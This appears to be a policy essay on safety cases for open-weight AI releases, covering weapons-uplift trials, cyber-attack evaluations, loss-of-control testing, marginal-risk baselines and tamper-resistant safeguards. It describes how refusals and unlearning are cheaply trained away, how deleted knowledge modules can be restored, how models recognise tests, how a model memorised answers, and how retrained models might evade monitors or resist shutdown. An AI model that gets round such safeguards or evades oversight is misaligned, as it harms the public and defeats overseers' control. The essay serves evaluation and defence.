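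Amazon has run a larger trial, but it tested only planning. Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a frontier model that Amazon had not yet released. Most played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. One group used the model from the start, and another wrote plans without it and revised them with its help the next day. Experts then marked the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

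Only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the study's definition of material uplift. The biology plans improved the least. Nobody carried out a plan, so the result depends on experts' guesses about whether each one would have worked.

Amazon then retrained the model to resist the problematic requests and updated its content filters, and in a second test the model no longer crossed the threshold. The first result would be a better guide to the risk of an open-weight release, because a determined user could probably remove both protections.

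### From hacking exercises to defended networks

Cyberattacks happen on computers, so using a capable model to carry one out requires no laboratory skill. But real attacks are longer than most tests, and defenders may be trying to stop them. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player usually knows that there is a weakness to find. To attack a company, a hacker has to find a way in, obtain passwords, move from one machine to another and reach something valuable, without knowing whether any approach can work.

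Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time. It completes the whole attack only 36% of the time. If it can notice when a step fails and retry it once with the same chance of success, it completes the attack about 95% of the time. Testers can therefore infer little about a long attack from a high score on short tasks unless they also measure how well the model recovers from mistakes.

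Cyber ranges test whether a model can link the steps of an attack, but a failing result can soon be out of date. Many of gpt-oss's failures in OpenAI's cyber tests came from poor persistence and trouble with tools, which general progress in AI agents could fix. The Singapore Consensus on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and calls for harder tests of offensive ability.

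A range without active defenders also leaves out the chance that people or monitoring software will detect the attack. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each step, an attacker completes 20 steps unnoticed only 36% of the time. Retrying helps a model in an undefended range, but on a defended network each failed attempt gives someone another chance to notice. Defenders can also change passwords or disconnect a machine halfway through, which forces the attacker to start again.

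A model's success on an undefended range is therefore good evidence of danger to organisations that don't monitor for attacks, and weaker evidence of danger to a well-guarded bank. That is only slightly reassuring, because criminals can choose their victims. If one company in 100 is as exposed as the range, a group that scans 10,000 companies has 100 suitable targets. A developer needs to estimate how common such targets are before it can estimate expected harm from a range result.

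A model's failure to break into an undefended cyber range (a simulated network) is stronger evidence of safety, because defenders would only make the attack harder. But the range has to be realistic. A real company may have a leaked password or an old, unpatched server that makes it easier to attack than the simulated one.

Real incidents provide some of the evidence that cyber ranges lack. Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' analyses indicating that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an organisation with real defenders. That incident is stronger evidence about the most capable hosted models than about any particular open-weight one, but it makes it hard to argue that success in simulations never carries over to live systems. A lack of known incidents is much weaker evidence of safety, because victims don't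 detect every attack and often can't tell which model the attacker used.

### Loss of control when other people run the model

For loss of control, a developer has no equivalent of the novice trial and no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. The developer can test whether a model can escape human control and whether it tends to try.

Tests of what a model tends to do carry over poorly to open-weight models. A developer might observe thousands of tasks in which its model never resists being shut down. Someone else can retrain the model to pursue a goal whatever the consequences, perhaps just to make it a more persistent assistant, and connect it to a bank account and a set of servers. The original tests don't cover this version. Their results are uncertain even for the released version, because models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio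 and colleagues.

The developer can test a sample of likely modifications. It might retrain the model for long tasks, remove its refusals, give it ordinary agent software and check whether its behaviour changes. These tests would catch a tendency that appears after common kinds of retraining, but not one that somebody creates deliberately or by an unusual method.

Evidence that the model lacks the necessary abilities would be stronger. Testers could deliberately train a copy to avoid oversight, then measure whether it can hide its actions from a monitor, obtain money and computing power, and keep running after someone tries to stop it. If even this copy fails at the early steps, the model's tendencies matter less. Such tests often assume that a model must steal its own weights from the developer before it can run elsewhere, but an agent running on an open-weight model could download them.

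Researchers haven't agreed on what result would be alarming. The Singapore Consensus still calls for research on better ways to assess whether models can and would undermine control, and on clear red lines for those assessments. For now, a developer can make a reasonable safety argument for a model that is bad at long independent tasks. If the model is good at them, the argument would depend on how other people will train and supervise it, and the developer has almost no evidence about that.

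### Setting a cut-off

Evaluators usually start with a cheap test, such as comparing a model's score on a set of questions with experts' scores. If the model does clearly worse, they treat it as too weak to help someone cause harm and stop there. If it matches the experts, the result shows only that the model might be dangerous, and the natural next step is a trial with people. Experts choose the questions at the start and decide at the end how much improvement in the trial would matter.

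A screening test can raise a false alarm, as high scores on biology questions may have done in 2025. A trial can correct that mistake, but it can't catch a dangerous model that the screening test missed, because that model never gets a trial.

Suppose the cheap test misses 10% of the models that would double novices' odds of success. It flags the rest, which then go to a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which had a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. The two steps together would miss 68% of these models. A second test improves safety only if a model must pass both tests and an inconclusive trial doesn't count as a pass.

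The rule for judging a trial's results matters as much as the trial's size. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the model raised a measure by at least 10% of its range and the increase was statistically significant, both for people writing new plans and for people revising old ones. They also used a stricter significance test because they were checking many measures. These rules reduce false alarms but make it easier to miss a real effect. In chemistry, the model's help with revising the operational side of plans, such as avoiding the police, came close to the threshold but didn't count as material uplift.

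A fixed margin of ten percentage points can also hide large relative changes in small risks. By one average of the experts' ratings, biological plans written with the model's help had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the chance without the model had been zero, the increase would have been only 2.6 points. A rise from 0.5% to 2.6% would have made the risk about five times as large, but the increase of 2.1 points would still have been below the margin.

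A safety case would be better if it started from the harm threshold and worked backwards. Suppose 20 untrained people a year attempt a biological attack, one in 1,000 would succeed without the model, and a success costs $5 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If the developer can accept another $100 million a year, the model may at most double the chance of success. Multiplying that chance by 1.42, the trial's best estimate, would add $42 million, which is within the limit, but multiplying it by 2.62, the upper end of the trial's interval, would add $162 million, which is over it.

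When the developer carries the burden of proof, the safety case should use the upper end of the range. A small trial then makes release harder to justify, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger one. The calculation still assumes that a model helps an attacker by the same proportion as it helped students with harmless tasks, and no trial can check that directly.

Experts have to supply that assumption, and their record here is mixed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of the laboratory trial came out. The respondents predicted that the models' help would more than double the completion rate. They also overestimated how many people would finish without a model.

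Experts can also judge how much a model might help groups that nobody has studied in a trial. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Teams of experts are much harder to recruit for a trial than students, and success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new.

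Trials are slow as well. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The post for METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that companies run on each new model. If a trial shows more uplift than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. The proposal covers only releases that a company can at least partly reverse. For open weights, the trial has to come before release, and it has to use a model at least as helpful as the modified versions that attackers are likely to have.

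## Comparing the model with what is already available

Few developers can afford a trial large enough to rule out a dangerous effect, so many argue instead that their model adds little to what people can already get. This marginal-risk argument is easier to support because the developer only has to compare models, and two models that do equally well on a good set of tests are probably about equally dangerous. The result depends heavily on which existing models the developer chooses.

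### The marginal-risk framework

A policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others recommended measuring the risk of open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies", according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI. The usual framework, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out later, in 2024, has six steps, shown here with an invented example.

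| Step | Example: criminals who lock a company's files and demand a ransom |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Five people with $100,000 and three months attack medium-sized companies |
| Analyse the existing risk without open models | How often they succeed with hacking tools they can buy |
| Analyse the existing defences | Backups, software updates and network monitoring |
| Give evidence of the marginal risk | How much more often they succeed with the model |
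| Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against | Whether companies can install updates as fast as the model finds weaknesses |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | The tests had no active defenders, and the number of gangs is a guess |

In the second step, Kapoor and colleagues assume a world with no open models to assess what open models as a class add to older technology. They found too little research to answer this for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that people who disagreed about the risks had often studied different steps of the framework and made different assumptions.

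The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also analysed marginal risks and benefits in its July 2024 report. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that the report looked at the specific risks of open weights, not the risks of AI in general. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that even with perfect forecasts of what models can do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". The NTIA took this difficulty as a reason to wait before restricting anything, but in a safety case it counts against release.

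Developers have since turned the framework into a test for single releases and changed the baseline. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models as well as with its own o3. DeepSeek now sorts new models partly by whether they match the strongest open-weight one (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Both companies are asking how much one more open model adds to the existing ones. That is a sensible question about a single release, but the answer will usually be much smaller than for the original question.

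### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

The AI company Thinking Machines published the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. Willison's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the model has 975 billion weights and was the company's first open-weight model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company was more interested in making a model customers could adapt than in beating OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks. The company therefore focused its safety assessment mainly on whether Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

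Thinking Machines first ran its own tests. Some measured the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. Others covered openly harmful requests, misuse of tools, and harmful prompts paired with similar-looking harmless ones in 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage, and for whether the model could detect that it was being tested. They found either no meaningful new capability compared with existing open-weight models or, where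 safeguards were the relevant question, no meaningfully weaker safeguards.

The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and reran the weapons and cyber tests. These versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. For loss of control, Thinking Machines used a more demanding baseline, public frontier models, and found Inkling materially less capable, according to *Inkling-NVFP4*, a version of the model card.

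Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It also wrote that showing a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient", because a model that is no more capable than its rivals can still be easier to misuse. For example, a novice who can't describe what went wrong with a cell culture could show a model a photograph of it. The company therefore considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its customisability or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use.

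The assessment is weakest on whether the models broaden access. It argues that they don't meaningfully do so because equally strong or stronger models can already be downloaded. But this only repeats that Inkling isn't more capable, and doesn't address whether it is easier to use. Testing that would have meant giving some novices Inkling and others an existing model, then comparing how far they got.

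The published evidence is also thin. In its account of the release decision, Thinking Machines doesn't name the models it compared Inkling with or give any scores, and Willison found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. The company says it trained Inkling to comply, but doesn't mention training it on specialist material to make it better at dangerous tasks, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The conclusion is plausible for a model that wasn't meant to lead the field, but an outside reviewer would have to take much of it on trust.

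### Which existing models should count

A model may add nothing to what hosted models can do but a lot to what people can download. Consider again the criminal groups that make 200 serious attacks a year, with damage of $50 million per success. Suppose 1% of attacks would succeed without AI and 3% would succeed with the new model once somebody has removed its refusals. The harm it appears to add depends on the baseline:

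| Baseline | Attacks that succeed | Harm the new model appears to add per year |
|---|---|---|
| Best hosted model, tested without its safeguards | 3% | $0 |
| Best hosted model, with the safeguards criminals actually face | 1.6% | $140 million |
| Best downloadable model, with its refusals removed | 1.5% | $150 million |
| No AI | 1% | $200 million |

The baseline for a safety case should be the best help each group of attackers can actually get. For criminals, that is the hosted model with its safeguards. The first row is the wrong baseline because they can't use the hosted model without them. Compared with the safeguarded model, the new model fails if the limit is $100 million a year.

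Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, its hosted model of April 2026, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and thought it capable enough at hacking to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a later comparison of the two models by Anthropic's researchers.

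Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. ExploitBench uses vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. This difference could easily be chance. On another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while the earlier GLM-5.2 always failed. GLM-5.3 therefore added little to what Mythos Preview could already do on ExploitBench, but most criminals couldn't use Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so a reviewer should want independent tests before relying on these numbers.

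Hosted models still belong in the baseline, because their safeguards sometimes fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer that counts help from jailbroken models has to estimate how much an attacker would get before the hosting company fixed the jailbreak or closed the account.

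Models that are equally capable can also differ greatly in price. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* compared the cost of tasks that two models both solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A criminal with $1,000 could pay for 80 such tasks with the first model and about 3,500 with the second. A cheap model can therefore increase the number of attacks even if it can't do anything new.

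### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Researchers often measure the gap between open and closed models in months. If the best open-weight model of July matches the best closed model of March, the lag is four months. The NTIA recommended in 2024 that the US government track this lag, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

Several organisations now measure what AI models can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a similar Epoch index for cybersecurity. AISI runs short hacking tasks and longer simulated attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tests individual models.

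| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Overall capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro on short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
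| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 months |

The French non-profit SaferAI also put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. This is another reason not to assume that attackers can already use a hosted model's abilities.

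The lag depends on what researchers measure. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't led the field in hacking even when new. A developer could make the same model look close to the frontier or far from it by choosing a convenient measure, so a safety case should compare models separately for each pathway to harm.

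The individual estimates are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. Both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2) fall within that range, although OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The errors in different models' scores probably run in the same direction, which would make the gaps between them more reliable than the range suggests. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Attackers who retrain a model could shorten the lag further.

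A lag behind closed models also doesn't show that an open-weight model is safe to release. CAISI reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench when AISI and CAISI tested it, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. But Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking only weeks earlier, so people without access to the leading models gained a model that was better at hacking.

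### How small additions accumulate

When the limit on added harm is a percentage, small additions compound. Suppose a rule allows an open-weight release if it raises expected harm by no more than 5% above the level with existing models, and ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds 4%. Every release passes and becomes part of the baseline for the next. If harm starts at 100 and defences stay the same, the total after n releases is

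100 × 1.04<sup>n</sup>

After ten releases, the baseline has risen 48%, from 100 to 148. After 18, it has more than doubled. Each release raises the baseline, and nothing in the rule lowers it.

The original framework was less exposed to this problem because its baseline was a world without open models. A developer that switches to a baseline of current open-weight models stops counting the harm that earlier releases added, whether or not anyone intends this.

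Ordinary tests can't detect steps this small. Suppose the best existing model solves 40 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 42, a relative improvement of 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from 12 points worse to 16 points better. Even if the two models scored the same, it would take about 3,200 tasks per model to show with 95% confidence that the new one was no more than two points better. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce that number somewhat. A finding of "no significant difference" on a few hundred tasks is therefore compatible with a much larger increase than the rule allows, and successive releases could raise the baseline faster than anyone can measure.

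### Limits on the total

One remedy is for developers to compare every new model with a fixed baseline, the models that were available on a chosen date. The second release in the example would fail, because the total would be 8.2% above the starting point. Open weights make this practical, since testers can keep copies of the old models and rerun them whenever a test improves. But if other developers have published stronger models since that date, withholding one more doesn't make those models unavailable. Someone also has to decide when to update the baseline. If a regulator updated it every year and allowed a 5% increase each time, harm could still rise by 63% in ten years.

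A cumulative limit adds up the increases from successive releases and blocks any release that would take the total above, say, 20%. Four of the ten releases would pass, and the fifth would take the total to 21.7%. A company can apply such a limit to its own models without anyone else's cooperation, but ten companies that each used up a 20% allowance could together raise harm about sixfold. A shared limit would prevent this, but somebody would have to track the total, and developers would have a reason to publish quickly before the allowance ran out. The total would also have to account for overlap, because two similar models published in the same week might each raise harm by 4% on its own but by little more than 4% together.

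An absolute ceiling comes from a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, whatever the level was before. If the ceiling is 130, the first six releases pass and the seventh fails. The ceiling doesn't move when a competitor publishes a model. But the developer must estimate total harm or set a capability threshold, the difficult work that the marginal-risk argument was supposed to avoid. A ceiling can also block a release that would add almost no harm when another company's model has already passed the limit.

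Combining these approaches would work better than using any one alone. Below the ceiling, a developer could rely on comparing the model with what attackers can already get, while also measuring the total increase in risk since a fixed date so that small increases aren't overlooked. Above the ceiling, low marginal risk wouldn't be enough to justify release. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should release advanced models openly, so for now each company chooses its own baseline and decides whether to have a ceiling.

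### Untested models and rivals' releases

The baseline may include models whose developers published little or nothing about their dangers. Z.ai, for example, published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. A developer that wants to cite such a model has to put as much effort into testing it as into testing its own. If it tests the older model carelessly, it will underestimate the baseline and overstate the risk its own model adds. Overestimating the baseline is more dangerous because it hides risk that the release would add.

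Tests can overstate what an existing model can do if it saw the answers in training. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find vulnerabilities that researchers had deliberately put into open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Memory would help less with a company's private software. A developer that used those scores as its baseline could overestimate what attackers can already do, and then conclude that its own model adds nothing. Testers can reduce this problem by using new code that none of the models could have seen.

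Even when the baseline is well tested, a company that carelessly publishes a dangerous model makes it easier for every later developer to pass a marginal-risk test. A later developer could reply that the harm is already done and that withholding its own model would only deprive people of something useful. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, made a similar argument about the restrictions on Mythos in June 2026.

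The argument was premature at the time, because CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which had come out that month, "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking. A safety case should count only models that people can already download, not those that rivals are expected to publish. Otherwise, two companies could each release a dangerous model because they expect the other to do so. Both predictions would then come true, even though neither company might have released its model first.

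The argument that a release adds little risk is much stronger when a comparable model is already available, but two models with the same score may still have different abilities. Suppose each model solves 40 of 100 tasks, but they have only 25 of those in common. An attacker who uses both can solve 55, so the second model adds 15 tasks even though its score is no higher. Developers should therefore report how many tasks their model solves that no existing open-weight model can, as well as its total score.

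A new release can also help other companies build stronger models. Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot had assessed only what attackers could do with Kimi K2.5, it would have missed this contribution to later models. Such contributions are hard to estimate and can be beneficial, but a developer can't assume they are zero just because a rival's model scores the same today.

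## Safeguards built into the weights

If a model would help attackers more than existing models do, the developer's only remaining option is to build a safeguard into the weights that survives retraining. Refusals aren't enough, because people can train them away cheaply. The safeguard has to affect what the model knows, so that even if someone retrains the model to answer every dangerous question, it answers most of them badly.

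The developer would have to prove that the dangerous ability is absent from the published weights, or that restoring it would take more resources than the listed attackers have. In practice both arguments depend on the attackers' resources, because someone with enough text and computing power can teach a model a subject it has never seen. Tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives attempts to train it away, is therefore best measured by the money, time and skill an attacker needs to undo the safeguard.

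### Removing knowledge after training

Researchers first tried to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models through unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose one ability and keep the rest. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes harmful text and leaves that activity unchanged for harmless text. Another trains the model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible on texts about the unwanted subject.

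Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) introduced a training method called TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR simulates attackers who fine-tune the model and adjusts the weights so that these attacks achieve less. The researchers used it to restrict weapons-related knowledge and to preserve refusals of harmful requests, and concluded that it was the first method to withstand the red-teaming they considered.

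Qi and colleagues (2024) soon challenged that conclusion, finding that results like these depend heavily on how researchers set up the tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) decided against using TAR in their study, *Deep Ignorance*, partly because Qi's team and another group had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

*TamperBench* shows that a defence can seem to work if it is tested only against a weak attack. The benchmark scores a model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful. On one of Alibaba's Qwen models, tuning a defence called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples, lowered the score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, the model scored at least 0.82 with every version of the defence.

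TAR did slightly better in the same tests. On one Llama model it lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the share of correct answers on a general knowledge test fell from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Some of the apparent safety may come from the model being less capable overall.

These tests cover refusals, but unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from the model, has a similar record. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing techniques with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. *TamperBench* cites a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best defences last only several hundred when a different team attacks them.

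### Filtering the training data

Pretraining data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested how well this works for biology.

The filter has two stages. First, a program checked every training document for key terms that a language model had drawn from about 24,000 documents on biology that could be misused. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and needed no further review. In the second stage, a small classifier read the rest and judged whether each one was dangerous or only mentioned pathogens in passing. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

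They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For a strongly filtered model, they removed every document that the word list had caught, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. For a weakly filtered model, they used the classifier in the final stage, which removed only about 5% of the documents there.

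The researchers measured the effect with a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, though circuit breaking lowered the score further. The filter caused no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

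The filter's main advantage was that it made the models more resistant to attack. The researchers retrained each model on text about the filtered subject for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by circuit breaking. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own work is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

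### When the attacker supplies the information

A model trained on filtered data can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking still answered badly, so the two safeguards complement each other. No combination stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

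O'Brien and colleagues argue that if someone can search for the right document, they can also read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the answer is a single fact, but less so when a model can read 20 papers, notice that two of them disagree and help work out why an experiment failed. An attacker could also give a filtered model a web browser, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss.

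The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on false information. They had Claude rewrite the dangerous papers to include errors, then mixed these versions into the training data. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

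The models in the study were weaker than other open-weight models of the same size and had no training as chatbots or agents. The study shows that filtering training data can keep factual knowledge out of a small model, but not how much a far larger model could infer from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

### Finer filters and larger models

Dropping whole documents from the training data discards useful text, because a dangerous passage may be only two sentences of a long article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They either ignored the unwanted tokens when updating the weights or replaced them with a blank marker. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, while keeping the rest of biology.

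Both kinds of filtering worked better as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about one 30th. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions and answered everyday health questions correctly about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model. It could still learn to refuse medical questions, despite a concern that a model might need to understand a subject to recognise it.

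The factor of 7,000 is how much filtering slows learning during the original training. An attacker starts from a finished model already trained on language and general science, so restoring the filtered knowledge takes far less training than that factor would imply. In a direct comparison, Rathi and Radford found filtering ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method, close to what O'Brien and colleagues had found.

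*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) directly measured what it takes to restore a capability after filtering. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting what a mutation will do. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that left out proteins from viruses. Increasing model size improved predictions of mutation effects in viral proteins only about a third as much for the filtered models as for unfiltered ones. For other proteins, the improvement was almost equal.

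Retraining on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. The rented computing cost about $1 for a model with 150 million weights and $47 to $79 for the largest model, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. It is hard to extrapolate from these results, because they found that larger models needed a greater share of the original amount of training data to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford had found the opposite in language models.

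The filter's effect also varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, most of the loss in predicting mutations came from one family, the retroviruses. The family that includes influenza showed almost no loss. A safety case based only on the average effect would have overstated the filter's protection against influenza.

Keeping the filtered data from attackers wouldn't fully protect the model either. Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had never excluded. This closed 63% of the gap between its original performance on viral proteins and that of the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so it stayed ahead, but an attacker may care more about what a model can do than whether a better one could exist.

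### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people with a good reason to use it, such as vaccine researchers, unless the developer trains a second model for them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way to get both models from one training run, using a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

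A language model has many layers, and much of the processing in each layer happens in one large block of weights. GRAM adds several small blocks, or modules, beside it, one for each sensitive subject. Labels on the training data tell the program which weights to use and adjust:

- On ordinary text, the main block always runs and learns. The program sometimes switches on a random module as well, so that the model gets used to working with or without it.
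- On a virology paper, the main block and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the paper, but the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).

Most of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module. A developer can delete the module before publishing the weights and keep a complete copy for vetted users.

Roland and colleagues first tried this on children's stories, using a model with 26 million weights and treating a few topics as sensitive subjects. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers. This model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Finally, they compared models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

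Performance was measured as a compute ratio, where 0.6 on a subject means that a model predicts text about it as well as a standard model does after 60% of its training. In the children's stories, topics whose modules stayed in place averaged 0.95. With one topic's module deleted, the model scored 0.61 on that topic, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never read stories about it. The score doesn't fall to zero because much of predicting a story depends on general knowledge of language.

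GRAM also closely matched filtering on the real subjects at every model size tested. It used a fifth of the training compute, because filtering needed five separate models to cover the same combinations of subjects. The gap between having a subject and not having it widened as models grew. An unlearning method tested for comparison looked effective at first, but brief retraining reversed most of its effect.

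GRAM has a clear advantage when the labels are incomplete, as they would be in practice. With half the labels missing, the removed subjects averaged 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. A filter leaves an unlabelled virology paper in the training data, and the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, the virology module has already specialised, so it seems to absorb much of the content of the unlabelled papers.

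These results are preliminary evidence for a safety case. The attack used about 500,000 tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help someone carry out a task. They also don't know how the later training that turns a model into a chatbot would affect the separation.

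A developer that keeps the modules also risks having them stolen. Roland and colleagues found that gradually switching a module back on restores the ability to its original level without retraining. Anyone who stole the virology module could attach it to the public weights, so the safety case for the open model would depend partly on the security of the developer's computers.

### Comparing restoration cost with a budget

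A rough estimate of what an attacker would have to spend is

restoration cost = (number of training runs × cost per run) + cost of the text + skilled labour

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one retraining run large enough to undo the effect of the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 for an attacker who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text could be the main obstacle. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help to assemble something similar.

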